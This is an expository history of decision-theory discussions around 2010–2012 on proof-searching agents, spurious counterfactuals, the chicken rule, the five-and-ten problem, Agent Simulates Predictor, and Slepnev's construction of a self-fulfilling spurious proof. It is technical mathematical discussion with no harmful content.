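The same problem arises for any agent that can't prove what its actions are worth. Letting the agent use probabilities is an obvious remedy, but one reader showed that this can fail badly even if the probabilities look very accurate.

The reader began with a limit of Slepnev's argument. Suppose the search finds that action 1 gives 5 and action 2 gives 1,000. The agent takes action 2 and does get 1,000, but the argument doesn't show that it would have got 5 for action 1. The reader doubted that this could hurt a proof-searching agent unless the world was so complicated that the proofs were too long. The first formal example of a valid proof that leads an agent to choose badly appeared in March 2012.

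An agent that uses probabilities is easier to mislead. Suppose there are finitely many actions and utilities, and a module assigns a probability to every statement of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". The agent multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The reader once thought one could judge such a module by how much probability it gave to false statements.

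Suppose a world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and a bad module assigns 99% to "action 1 gives 1" and 99% to "action 2 gives 5". If we put the remaining 1% on a utility of 0 in both cases, action 1 scores 0.99 and action 2 scores 4.95. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, 995 less than action 1 would have returned.

| Statement | Module's probability | Is it true, given that the agent takes action 2? |
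|---|---|---|
| If action 1, then 1 | 99% | Yes, because the agent doesn't take action 1 |
| If action 1, then 1,000 | 0% | Yes, and it also follows from the world's code |
| If action 2, then 5 | 99% | Yes, because this is what happens |

Both statements the module assigned high confidence to are true. The first is a spurious counterfactual, and the agent made it true by relying on it. If the agent had ignored the module and taken action 1, it would have received 1,000 and the statement would have been false.

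The leftover 1% can change the agent's choice. If the module had assigned action 1's leftover probability to 1,000, action 1 would have scored 10.99 and the agent would have chosen correctly. But if the module had assigned probability 1 to both of its statements, the scores would have been 1 and 5, and the agent would still have lost 995 even though the module gave no probability to any false statement.

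Penalizing the module for giving 0% to the true statement "if action 1, then 1,000" would penalize good modules too. Such statements are material implications, so when the agent doesn't take an action, every one about that action's utility is true. The module's probabilities for the action add up to 100%, so even a good module has to give most of these true statements a low probability. The reader had justified adding them up by saying that an action can't have two different utilities, which is correct only for what would actually happen if the agent took the action.

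One commenter concluded in a reply that a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", and that the difference between truth and provability might be the heart of decision theory. The proof-searching agent is safe in this world because it can easily prove from the code that action 1 gives 1,000, and by the uniqueness argument it can't also prove that action 1 gives 1. Whether "action 1 gives 1" is true depends on what the agent does, so the agent can't use its truth to decide what to do.

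The example exposed a problem with UDT's mathematical intuition module, which was still undefined. Requiring the module to have true beliefs about "if I do A, I get U" wouldn't be enough if "if" meant material implication. Dai had explained the module to one commenter, who now thought it couldn't work, because proving that it did would take far too many assumptions about how well-behaved it was. Human mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy those assumptions.

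### An axiom that the agent maximizes utility

Another reader tried to express the whole setup in logic, including the agent's goal. The reader numbered the actions in the opposite order from Slepnev, but I keep action 1 as one-boxing. A is the agent's action and W is the world's output.

- **Axiom 1:** A = 1 or A = 2.
- **Axiom 2:** Either A = 1 and W = 1,000,000, or A = 2 and W = 1,000.
- **Axiom 3:** If one action implies a higher utility than another, the agent doesn't take the other.

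By axiom 2, action 1 implies 1,000,000 and action 2 implies 1,000. Axiom 3 then rules out action 2, and axiom 1 leaves action 1. The reader thought this removed any appearance of contradiction, because the system never proves that the agent takes action 2, only that action 2 implies 1,000.

A reply got a contradiction by continuing the deduction:

1. The agent takes action 1, so "A = 2" is false.
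2. Therefore "if A = 2, then W = 1,000,000,000" is true.
3. Axiom 2 still gives "if A = 1, then W = 1,000,000".
4. By axiom 3, the agent doesn't take action 1.

The objector had first tried this with a utility of 0 for the untaken action, and the proposer correctly answered that 0 didn't lead to a contradiction. The objector then changed the 0 to a billion, and the proposer accepted the point.

Axiom 3 is essentially the second step in Drescher's A6 example. The proposer asked why an agent couldn't know that it maximizes utility. The objector answered that it could know this but couldn't use it while working out how the outcome depends on its decision. Slepnev's agent is programmed to pick the largest utility, but the theory in which it looks for proofs has no axiom that it does so.

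The objector also disliked axiom 2, because it gives the agent the link between actions and outcomes, which the agent is supposed to discover. The proposer tried rewriting axiom 3 to rule out a separate "final" action, but then wondered why the world would depend on anything except the final action, and went to read the earlier posts. The proposer also wrote a version with axioms about all possible agents. Any agent that decides 1 receives 1,000,000, any agent that decides 2 receives 1,000, and the real agent copies whichever one receives the most. This version avoids the contradiction above, because it compares agents that take different actions instead of supposing that one agent does something it doesn't do. But it still supplies the link between decisions and payoffs in advance.

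### Cooperation when the payoffs are uneven

Slepnev had already used proof search to get two different programs to cooperate, in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). He started with a single program that searches for a proof that it returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 otherwise, so if a short enough proof exists, the program returns 1. A version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof lengths then implies that such a proof does exist, and the program returns 1.

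For the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program looks for a proof that both return the same value, and cooperates if it finds one. If both find a proof, both cooperate, so their outputs match. The same reasoning then implies that both will find a proof. Slepnev had been studying the logic for only four days and warned that his proof might be wrong. He later reposted the proofs on the wiki at Nesov's request and thanked the readers who had checked them.

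These programs don't compare utilities. Under Slepnev's August post, he remarked that utility-maximizing agents would be "back to square one" if the payoffs were slightly different for the two players. A reader thought that the earlier argument could be extended to cover this case:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that agent 1 cooperates exactly when agent 2 does.
2. Then a slightly longer proof shows agent 1 that it gets, say, 5 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects.
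3. Agent 1 takes the better option and cooperates. Agent 2 does the same with its own payoffs.
4. So if there is a short proof that their choices match, they do match. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both cooperate.

Slepnev objected to step 3. A proof in PA that agent 1 cooperates must show that the agent won't also find a theorem giving defection a higher value, such as "if I defect, I get 42". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that theorem along with every other statement. Ruling out such a theorem therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which an agent reasoning in PA can't do.

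The reader agreed and marked the original comment as wrong. Step 3 is true if PA is consistent, but Löb's theorem requires PA itself to prove that if there is a proof that the choices match, then they do match. Slepnev's earlier programs met this requirement because finding one proof was enough to make them cooperate. A utility maximizer cooperates only if there is also no proof of a better outcome.

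One reply was that the agent could check that none of the shorter proofs recommended a different action. But the argument assumes only that a proof exists, not that it has any particular length, so it isn't clear where the checking should stop. The discussion became so tangled that the commenter gave up on it.

Nesov suggested changing the agent so that it would cooperate as soon as it proved that cooperating gives X and defecting gives Y, with X larger than Y. Slepnev thought this would probably work, but said it wasn't utility maximization because a proof that defecting was better wouldn't make the agent defect. The reader pointed out that if PA is consistent and proves that defecting is better, it can't also prove that cooperating is better, so the agent defects by default. The agent would defect against a program that always cooperates, for example. Slepnev admitted that he had missed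 this and called it "really good".

The reader then generalized the idea to other games with two options per player. The agent plays the option with the best guaranteed payoff unless it can prove that the other one gives more. Slepnev was skeptical that any such method could settle bargaining problems, and gave an example in which two programs each ask for a number of dollars. If the requests add up to $10 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The sort of algorithm the reader wanted would ask for $5 against a copy of itself, but against a program that always asks for $9, it would maximize its payoff by asking for $1. So anyone playing against it would do better to submit the $9 program than a copy of the algorithm.

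The reader didn't think this was decisive, because an agent that reasons about the whole world should also consider how its policy affects whether people leave $9 programs around. But the reader gave up on the algorithm anyway, because it might keep two agents from an outcome they would both prefer. If each agent sticks to its default unless it can prove that switching is better, they may be unable to reach an outcome in which only one of them switches.

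### Weighting unproved assumptions

Nesov proposed a method for an agent that can't prove any theorem of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". The agent would add an unproved assumption X and look for theorems of the form "if X and agent() = A, then world() = U". For each action, it would collect the pairs of X and U it found, multiply each utility by one divided by the length of X so that shorter assumptions counted for more, and add up the results. Nesov expected the calculation to be valid for the action the agent chose, for the same reason as in Slepnev's post.

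Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false". The agent can then prove any utility for any action, and because "false" is very short, these utilities get a large weight. If "false" has length 1, a theorem that assigns an action a utility of a billion adds a billion to that action's score. The agent can prove such theorems for every action, with larger and larger utilities, so it can't use the scores to compare actions.

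Nesov added a note to his comment saying that the method didn't work as intended, though he still felt there must be a way around the problem. Another reader mentioned relevant and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. These would handle the case where X is "false", but X could also be "world() = 1,000,000,000", which is also short and implies a utility of a billion for any action without going through a contradiction.

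A different commenter objected that the agent would give zero probability to every assumption it hadn't explored, which could take it arbitrarily far from the best decision. Someone else proposed taking the assumptions from the world-program. If the program contains a function fact() that returns 1 or 0, the agent can work out what each action yields in either case without ever assuming "false". But it then needs a probability for fact() = 1, and the commenter could only suggest that it use a prior or "magically infer" one.

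## 2011 to March 2012: a rule against predicting one's own action

Slepnev's August 2010 agent checked every proof up to a fixed length and then acted on the best theorem it found. By the end of 2011 he regarded the fixed length as a defect. He called it a "magic constant" because the programmer has to choose it and can't work it out from the world-program alone. If it is too low, the search ends before the agent reaches the useful proofs.

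Simply removing the limit doesn't help. The agent then needs some other reason to stop, and the obvious one is that it has found a theorem for every action. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both, and it finds these two theorems first:

- If agent() = 1, then world() = 0.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

The agent takes both boxes. That makes "agent() = 1" false, so the first theorem is true and the proof system has proved nothing false. The system could also have proved that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, but the agent stopped searching before finding that proof. The 2010 agent avoided this problem because it kept searching after it had found one theorem for each action.

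Slepnev called theorems like the first one "silly" and the theorem about 1,000,000 "serious", but admitted that nobody could say exactly how the two kinds differed. He and Nesov found a way to exclude the silly theorems without defining them.

### The chicken rule with a halting oracle

Slepnev described the new agent in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that instantly determines whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do for all programs. To find out whether a formal system S, such as PA, can prove a statement, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches all the proofs in S for that statement ever stops. If it doesn't, S has no proof of the statement of any length, so the agent doesn't need a limit on proof length.

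The agent has three steps:

1. If S proves "agent() ≠ a" for some action a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u". If some action has no such theorem, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev described as playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had worked out an explicit version in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It was one of the conditions members of the decision theory list had been discussing under which an agent without an oracle would find the intended proofs. When Slepnev brought up an oracle in December, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much better result with one. Slepnev confirmed this history in the comments, adding that he always worried about seeming to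 claim priority.

In Newcomb's problem the agent takes one box. The proof has two parts.

**Lemma 1:** S proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000".

The 2010 agent relied on the same two theorems. S can prove both from the world-program alone, without any information about how the agent works.

**Lemma 2:** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

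Suppose S proved "if agent() = 1, then world() = 42".

1. By Lemma 1, S also proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000".
2. Since world() returns only one number, S can combine these theorems to prove "agent() ≠ 1".
3. The agent learns this from the oracle and returns 1.
4. S has therefore proved a false statement, which a sound system can't do.

The same argument works for action 2. A reader asked what would happen if S proved both "agent() ≠ 1" and "agent() ≠ 2". The agent would return whichever action it checked first, so S would again have proved something false. The search in step 2 can therefore find only 1,000,000 and 1,000, regardless of the search order, and the agent one-boxes.

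If S is sound, the agent never carries out the threat in step 1. The rule works by limiting what S can prove. Normally PA can prove what a program returns by following its run to the end. To follow this agent's run, S would have to prove that the oracle answers "no" in step 1, which means proving that S doesn't prove a certain statement. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so S would be proving its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules that out if S is consistent.

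For the same reason, S can't prove Lemma 2. One commenter took this to mean that the system behind Slepnev's proof must be unsound. The commenter argued that any system that proves the agent returns 1 also proves that it doesn't return 2, and the chicken rule would then make it return 2. After a long exchange, the others explained that the rule applies only to proofs in S. If S is PA, people can use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, to prove that the agent one-boxes, because ZFC is strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The agent never looks at proofs in ZFC. The agent would also work with ZFC as S, but then the proof that it one-boxes would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

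### "Inconsistent" becomes "unsound"

Slepnev originally wrote that a proof of the wrong utility would make S inconsistent. A reader called Misha corrected this, and Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" and credited Misha in the post. When another commenter went through the same step in detail, Slepnev replied, "I want people to read my math uncharitably and poke holes in it".

The correction affects what the agent does. Suppose there are two actions and the agent checks action 1 first. If S proves "agent() ≠ 1", S can also prove that this proof exists, because the proof can be checked line by line. S then proves "agent() = 1" from the agent's code, which is a contradiction. So the original word was right for the first action.

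The second action is different because even if S proves "agent() ≠ 2", it can't conclude that the agent returns 2 unless it shows that the agent found no proof of "agent() ≠ 1". That again requires S to prove its own consistency.

Two comments in the thread together supply an example. One mentioned the system made by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, which is consistent but unsound. The other derived what the agent does with a system that proves its own inconsistency, as this one does:

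1. S proves that S is inconsistent, so it proves that every statement has a proof in S, including "agent() ≠ 1".
2. From the agent's code, S concludes that the agent returns 1, and therefore proves "agent() ≠ 2".
3. S is in fact consistent, and it has proved "agent() = 1", so it doesn't prove "agent() ≠ 1".
4. The real agent therefore passes over action 1, finds that S proves "agent() ≠ 2", and returns 2.

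In Newcomb's problem this agent takes both boxes, whatever they contain. S is consistent but has proved a false statement. Requiring S to be sound prevents this, but the lemma needs only a weaker condition. According to a comment, when there are two actions, it is enough that S remains consistent after we add the axiom "S is consistent".

This analysis grew out of a mistake by Slepnev. A reader had asked how the agent would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that cooperates only if both players make the same move. Slepnev gave an eight-step argument that the agent would give up and its opponent would defect, and asked people to check it. In one step, he claimed that S can't prove the two players make the same move, because it can't rule out that the agent will play chicken. A commenter called Douglas pointed out that this step would apply just as well to an agent playing against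 itself, yet S can easily prove that agent() = agent(). Slepnev withdrew the argument. Nobody in the thread settled what happens between the two programs, and Slepnev's result covered the Prisoner's Dilemma only when both players were identical and had the same payoffs.

### What readers asked about the model

One reader asked why anyone needed proofs, since a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. The reply was that Slepnev's agent works for many different worlds.

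Another commenter doubted that the oracle made sense. A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, and its definition would be circular if it also had to answer questions about programs that call it. But Slepnev's agent only uses the oracle to check whether a search through proofs will stop, and that search is an ordinary program. The statements the search tries to prove do mention a program that calls the oracle, so S needs some assumptions about the oracle. Assuming that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question seems to be enough for the proof in the post.

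A reader asked whether the agent might give up in step 2 and was told that it was easy to write a world where it would. Slepnev's group wanted the agent to succeed on "fair" problems, where, as in the 2010 post, only the returned action affects the utility. But there was no strong argument that the worlds where the agent doesn't give up are exactly the fair ones. Someone suggested giving a utility of 0 to any action without a theorem. The reply was that this would work, but calling the resulting choice optimal would be misleading.

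Other readers tried to do without the chicken rule. In one proposal, the agent ignores any action that S proves it won't take and picks the best of the rest. If S proved that the agent takes action 1, the agent would take it without comparing the actions' utilities. One commenter replied that this was a kind of fatalism, because the agent would learn what it was bound to do without asking what it ought to do. The proposer had imagined S following the agent's comparison of utilities, but then realized that this would require S to reason about its own proofs in a way that leads to contradictions.

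Another proposal resembled Drescher's idea of choosing which facts to set aside. The agent would suppose an action, then add the facts it knows one at a time in a fixed order, dropping any that contradict the action or the facts already added. Facts about the rest of the world would come before the agent's source code. The person who replied had not seen the idea of an ordering before. But the proposal needed a list of facts about "the world except for the agent", and nobody knew how to separate the two when the agent might appear in the world-program in a form that was hard to recognize.

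One commenter briefly thought the rule had solved an old problem about counterfactuals. Since S never refutes "agent() = a", adding that statement to S gives a consistent theory of what happens if the agent does a, even for actions it won't take. According to a follow-up comment, replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyze would give the same result, but this requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, which was the original problem.

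### Two repairs the list had already discussed

Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested two ways to tell a spurious counterfactual from a useful one. People on the decision theory list had already considered both.

The first test compared proof lengths. A statement "if P, then Q" would be silly if S had a proof of "not P", or of Q, that was shorter than the shortest proof of the whole statement. For example, the agent should ignore "if I take one box, I get nothing" if the shortest proof of that statement relies on proving "I won't take one box".

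Slepnev objected that proof lengths depend on how the formal system is set up. Two systems can prove the same statements, but a proof that takes three lines in one may take a hundred in the other. He could therefore alter a system so that the bad proofs became the short ones and the test led the agent into the kind of trap Löb's theorem produces. Any proof that the agent behaves well would have to depend on the exact order in which the agent searches proofs, and the group had no general way to reason about that.

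The same reader also suggested trusting a counterfactual if S can prove it without using any facts about the agent, as in Lemma 1, but suspected that this would reject too much. Slepnev's reply supported that suspicion. Nobody tells the agent where its copies are, and if the world-program is scrambled, the agent may have to use facts about itself to work out that it is equivalent to the simple program.

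The second suggestion was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. Every action would then be possible, so the agent could use ordinary conditional probabilities. Slepnev replied that this works only if all copies of the agent make the same random errors at the same time, which isn't realistic in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The commenter then proposed using the errors only in proofs. The idea was to suppose that each agent has an independent probability p of being replaced by one that chooses randomly, and to see what happens as p approaches zero. By the commenter's calculation, an agent that had somehow proved it would take both boxes would still find that taking one box yields the million with probability 1 − p/2. Slepnev couldn't follow this, because the world-program calls agent() twice and the calculation didn't distinguish between the two calls. He thought the method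 would fail if the errors were independent.

He was right. Let p be 1% and suppose the agent normally takes both boxes. The forecast is "one box" only when an error occurs and the random choice is one box, which is 0.5% of the time. That probability doesn't depend on what the agent then does.

| Errors | Normal choice | Average from one box | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Both boxes | $5,000 | $6,000 |
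| Independent | One box | $995,000 | $996,000 |
| Identical | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

With independent errors, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, as it does in causal decision theory. The probability of getting the million from one box is p/2 if the agent normally takes both. The commenter answered that we can define the imaginary errors however we like, so we can have identical agents make identical errors. That requires a list of which parts of the world count as the same agent, and Slepnev wanted a precise way to produce that list before relying on it.

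### Two versions without an oracle

The oracle simplified the proof, but nobody can build such an oracle. In March 2012 Nesov and Slepnev each showed how to use the rule in an ordinary program.

Nesov had promised a more systematic account within a week of the December post and published it two and a half months late. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) explains the chicken rule by analogy with the halting problem. No program can predict what every program will do, because a program could run the predictor on itself and do the opposite. An agent can use the same trick, which Nesov called the diagonal step, against its own proof system.

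An ordinary agent can't stop its proof system from ever proving what the agent will do, because the system can eventually trace the agent's computation to the end. But the agent only has to prevent such a proof until it has decided. For Newcomb's problem, we can write out the two proofs in Lemma 1 and find a length L that neither exceeds. The agent first searches a larger set of proofs than those up to length L, and acts contrary to any prediction it finds about its own action. If it finds none, it looks for theorems about utilities and acts on them.

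The first search has to include proofs slightly longer than 2L. Suppose L is 50 and S has proofs of at most 50 lines both that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and that it yields nothing. Together they give a proof of a little over 100 lines that the agent doesn't one-box. The first search would find that proof and the agent would one-box, so S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, it has no proof of at most 50 lines that one-boxing yields nothing.

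The drawback is that the programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter called endoself also pointed out that the length of the first search is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could lengthen the proofs about the agent, which would increase L and require an even longer search. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the proofs don't involve the agent's code, but in general L must still be large enough after the search has grown.

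Slepnev's version, which he again credited partly to Nesov, lets the agent measure L for itself. He used a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. The agent works in two stages and then chooses:

1. Search for proofs of "if agent() = a, then world() = u" until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof of "agent() ≠ a". If there is one, return a.
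3. Otherwise, return the action with the best utility from the first stage.

Suppose the first stage finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. A proof has to state what it proves, including the code of the world-program, so L is probably longer than that code. A search up to 10^L would then include the simple proof that action 2 yields 10. The two proofs combine into a short proof of "agent() ≠ 2", so the agent returns 2 and S has proved a falsehood. If S is sound, the first stage finds only the intended values, and the agent takes the 10.

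One reader asked why a sound system would produce spurious proofs. Such proofs are valid because the agent doesn't take the action they describe. Slepnev had thought about this for so long that he'd forgotten to explain it, and he added the explanation to the post. Another reader thought an agent could skip the second stage, because it would always get the utility it expected from the action it took. The agent would get that utility, but if it found a proof that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 0, it would take action 1 and never discover that action 2 yields 10.

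Someone also questioned the choice of 10^L, pointing out that a search up to L + 1 would already catch any spurious proof that worked by first proving that the agent won't take the action, because that shorter proof would be within range. Slepnev agreed that this should work in practice. He used a fast-growing bound partly for reassurance and partly because it made the agent's behavior easier to prove. With L + 1, an agent could act on a proof of length L when a conflicting proof existed at length L + 10, and it would have little reason to prefer one over the other, whereas the larger bound guarantees a wide gap between the two lengths.

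Another commenter found related research on how long a system's shortest proof of a contradiction must be. A system such as ZF set theory can't prove its own consistency, but for each number n it can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. The commenter suggested that an agent might use this kind of limited guarantee, and Slepnev thought the references could be useful.

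Slepnev acknowledged that the method fails if the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. He expected that someone could construct such a problem, but hadn't found one. His proof also depends on how the world-program is written, so rewriting the program in an equivalent form could invalidate the proof. He accepted this because "equivalent" here only means that two programs return the same number, and he didn't think all such programs should count as the same decision.

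### Two problems called five-and-ten

In late December 2011, Luke Muehlhauser published "So You Want to Save the World", a LessWrong list of open problems in AI safety that included the five-and-ten problem as a bug in timeless decision theory. On 28 December a commenter objected that Muehlhauser had described a different problem, one that Lemma 2 solved in the oracle setting. The commenter used the name only for the problem of an agent that overrates the $5 because it knows it is a money-optimizer. The surviving version of the list refers readers to Drescher's 2009 comment instead.

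The two arguments start from different facts:

| | Five-and-ten problem | Spurious counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | It always takes the best option | It won't take the $5 |
| What it infers about the $5 | The $5 must be worth at least as much as the $10 | The $5 is worth any amount at all |
| Why the inference is valid | A maximizer that took the $5 would have had a reason | A false statement implies everything |

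The edit history of the wiki page on LessWrong also distinguishes the two problems. It attributes the second to certain UDT-like theories, in which knowing that a counterfactual is false makes the algorithm act on it, and calls it the "heavy ghost problem". People kept using "five-and-ten" for both in ordinary conversation.

Lemma 2 blocks both conclusions in Slepnev's model, though the commenter mentioned it only for the second. The lemma doesn't depend on how S derives a wrong utility. If S can prove from the world's code that the $5 is worth 5, any proof that it is worth 10 gives a proof that the agent won't take it. The chicken rule makes such a proof impossible if S is sound.

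A reader under Muehlhauser's post didn't see how a TDT agent could make the mistake, since considering an action cuts its connection to the comparison between $5 and $10. Someone replied that reaching that comparison correctly was "the whole point of the exercise". The agent doesn't know in advance which action its algorithm will produce, so it has to reason from "I take the $5" without drawing wrong conclusions. Another reader thought an agent that couldn't solve this would be much less intelligent than a human. Someone agreed that such an agent probably wouldn't build interstellar spaceships, but said this didn't show how to build one that avoids the error.

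### Agent simulates predictor

The chicken rule stops an agent from predicting its own action, but the agent can still predict others. This ability costs it a million dollars in "Agent simulates predictor", the problem that Drescher sent to the decision theory list in 2010. Drescher had distilled the problem from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Dai and others were discussing.

*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps, and the agent has 10^200 steps in which to decide. The agent can work out the forecast by simulating the predictor. Once it knows the forecast, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. But this reasoning takes more than 10^100 steps, so the predictor's simulation stops before the simulated agent chooses. The predictor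 puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes just that box in time, so it leaves the box empty. An agent that had to decide within 10^100 steps might have got the million.

The forum member orthonormal later set out a formal version, based on Slepnev's, in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, while the agent searches all proofs in PA. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and acts on the first proof it finds. If the predictor fills the box, PA can prove this by tracing the predictor's run, and so proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and doesn't prove that any action yields more. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this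 because it proves that PA is sound, so the predictor leaves the box empty. If the two swap proof systems, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

One reader of *Example decision theory problem* thought the predictor had an unfair advantage, because it can assume the agent's system is consistent, while the agent can't assume the same about the predictor's. If each system had an axiom stating that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent.

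Nesov tried to extend the diagonal step to this case. The predictor would forecast one-boxing only if it could prove it, and the agent would take both boxes if it proved, early in its search, that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then just forecast two boxes. Nesov explained that the agent was supposed to decide before it had run long enough to simulate the predictor. The agent would only need to prove that the forecast would be "one box" if it took one box. Dai asked how the agent was supposed to know which parts of the world to treat as opponents. Nesov replied that he hadn't proposed a complete algorithm, and he listed a proof that both sides one-box among the open problems. In 2019, Chris_Leong posted the question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* One commenter had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, but none covered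 ordinary programs without oracles. Another replied that some formal notions of fairness do include the problem.

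## Late March 2012: a valid proof that makes the agent choose badly

By March 2012, Nesov and Slepnev had designed agents whose searches avoided spurious proofs, but nobody had yet written a program that took the worse action because of one. Slepnev wrote such a program that month, after a disagreement in the comments on another member's post.

### Could an opponent plant a misleading proof?

The post was the first part of orthonormal's series *Decision Theories* (2012), which explained the group's theories by imagining a tournament for computer programs. The programs play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, and each can read the source code of its opponent and of the game. Orthonormal's first serious candidate, "naive decision theory", works much like Slepnev's 2010 agent. If it can't deduce a payoff for every output, it plays its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies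 where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone.

Orthonormal showed the danger with a one-player game that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b. The program should prove both payoffs and then output b. But it could just as consistently prove that it outputs a, then that a pays $1 and b pays $0, and therefore output a. The program's code includes the order in which it looks for proofs, and that order affects which of these statements it can prove.

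One reader thought this couldn't happen, because the program assumes each output in turn and, while assuming b, can't prove that it outputs a without contradicting itself. After another commenter replied, the reader saw that the contradiction was the problem, because the program can derive any payoff for b from it. The reader then called the argument very good, but thought it showed that the algorithm was underspecified, not necessarily faulty, since the description didn't settle which output the program would choose.

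Orthonormal suspected that a programmer who knew the agent's code in advance might be able to write an opposing program that made the useful proofs hard to reach. The agent would meanwhile find spurious proofs that helped the opponent.

Nesov called this "very speculative". An opponent can make itself harder to reason about, which lengthens the useful proofs, but he expected this to lengthen the spurious ones too. He didn't see how to push a spurious proof ahead of a useful one unless the agent sabotaged itself by deciding arbitrarily. He asked orthonormal to say only that nobody had proved such an attack impossible.

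Orthonormal agreed to mark the passage as speculation but still thought the attack could work. Orthonormal imagined an agent that searches for proofs the way a chess program searches for moves, trying the promising lines first. The opponent's code might contain something like Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, at a point the agent was bound to examine. This would lead the agent to a quick proof of "if I don't output a, I get −1000". Nesov asked where this sentence would be, whether it was in the code's comments, and why the agent would believe it. Orthonormal couldn't say exactly, and had no strong intuition about how to fool an agent that checks every proof up to a fixed length.

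Nesov then simplified the problem to an agent that begins by checking any proof it is given and accepts the conclusion if the proof is valid. A misleading proof would have to describe what the agent does when it reads that same proof, so it would apparently have to be longer than itself. Nesov didn't see a way around this, though he thought some trick with quining, which lets a program refer to its own code, might work. Orthonormal expected "room for malice if you leave the front door unlocked". Nesov later reported that Slepnev had posted a proof on the decision theory list that such an agent could be deceived, and told orthonormal, "So you were right!"

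Orthonormal had also posed the harder problem of writing an opponent that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma while the naive agent cooperates. One commenter worked out what this would take, using payoffs of $10 each for mutual cooperation and $1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets $11 and the cooperator gets $0. The agent can prove that cooperating with this opponent pays $0. To cooperate anyway, it must also prove that defecting pays less than $0, although the game has no negative payoffs.

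The commenter first thought a small change would protect the agent. With the change, the agent would act as soon as it proved that one action pays at least u and that not taking it pays at most u. It can quickly prove that defecting pays at least $1, so if it ever proved that cooperating pays $0, it would defect. But it can also quickly prove that cooperating pays at least $0, so if it found a spurious proof that defecting pays −$1 before the proof that cooperating pays $0, it would cooperate. The commenter noticed this and suggested adding the chicken rule.

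### Slepnev's construction

Slepnev published his example on 25 March as *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012). He credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and said Nesov and orthonormal had asked for a formal version. Under orthonormal's post, Slepnev traced Fallenstein's point to a comment on one of his own posts, but didn't say which one. The August 2010 thread is a likely place, because Fallenstein took part in it as Benja and it contains the example of a module that misleads an agent with true statements.

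In Slepnev's example, the world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a is best, the agent takes a. Otherwise it decides in some other way. To show that a is best, the proof must establish a statement of this form:

- if the agent takes a, the utility is u, and
- if the agent doesn't take a, the utility is at most u.

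Commenters called this a "moral argument" for a. Both parts are material implications.

Slepnev first tried giving the agent a fixed proof P, but ran into the obstacle Nesov had described. P would have to contain statements about what the agent does with P as its input, and no proof can contain all of itself plus other text. So Slepnev had a program, Q, generate the proof. The proof can then refer to Q's code, which may be much shorter than the proof Q returns.

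In this version, the world-program U runs the agent A on the proof that Q returns. The agent's action is therefore A(Q()), and the resulting utility is U(). The agent accepts only moral arguments about these two values.

Let X be the moral argument for action 1: "if A(Q()) = 1, then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1, then U() ≤ 5". Q searches through all possible proofs and returns the first proof of X it finds. X mentions Q, and Q's code contains X, so Slepnev used quining to define them together.

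X looks false, because the world's code pays 10 for any action except 1. But if the agent takes action 1, the second half of X has a false condition and is therefore true. The system can prove X as follows:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q goes through every proof, so it will find a proof of X and return it.
2. The agent checks the proof. It is valid and has the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, so the agent takes action 1.
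3. The world returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because the agent took action 1. So X is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 only follow what the programs do, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
6. Q finds that proof, the agent takes action 1, and the world returns 5.

The agent loses 5 by acting on a valid proof. One commenter asked whether the proof system was unsound, since it had proved that not taking action 1 yields at most 5. The commenter then saw that the agent makes this statement true by taking action 1, and withdrew the comment.

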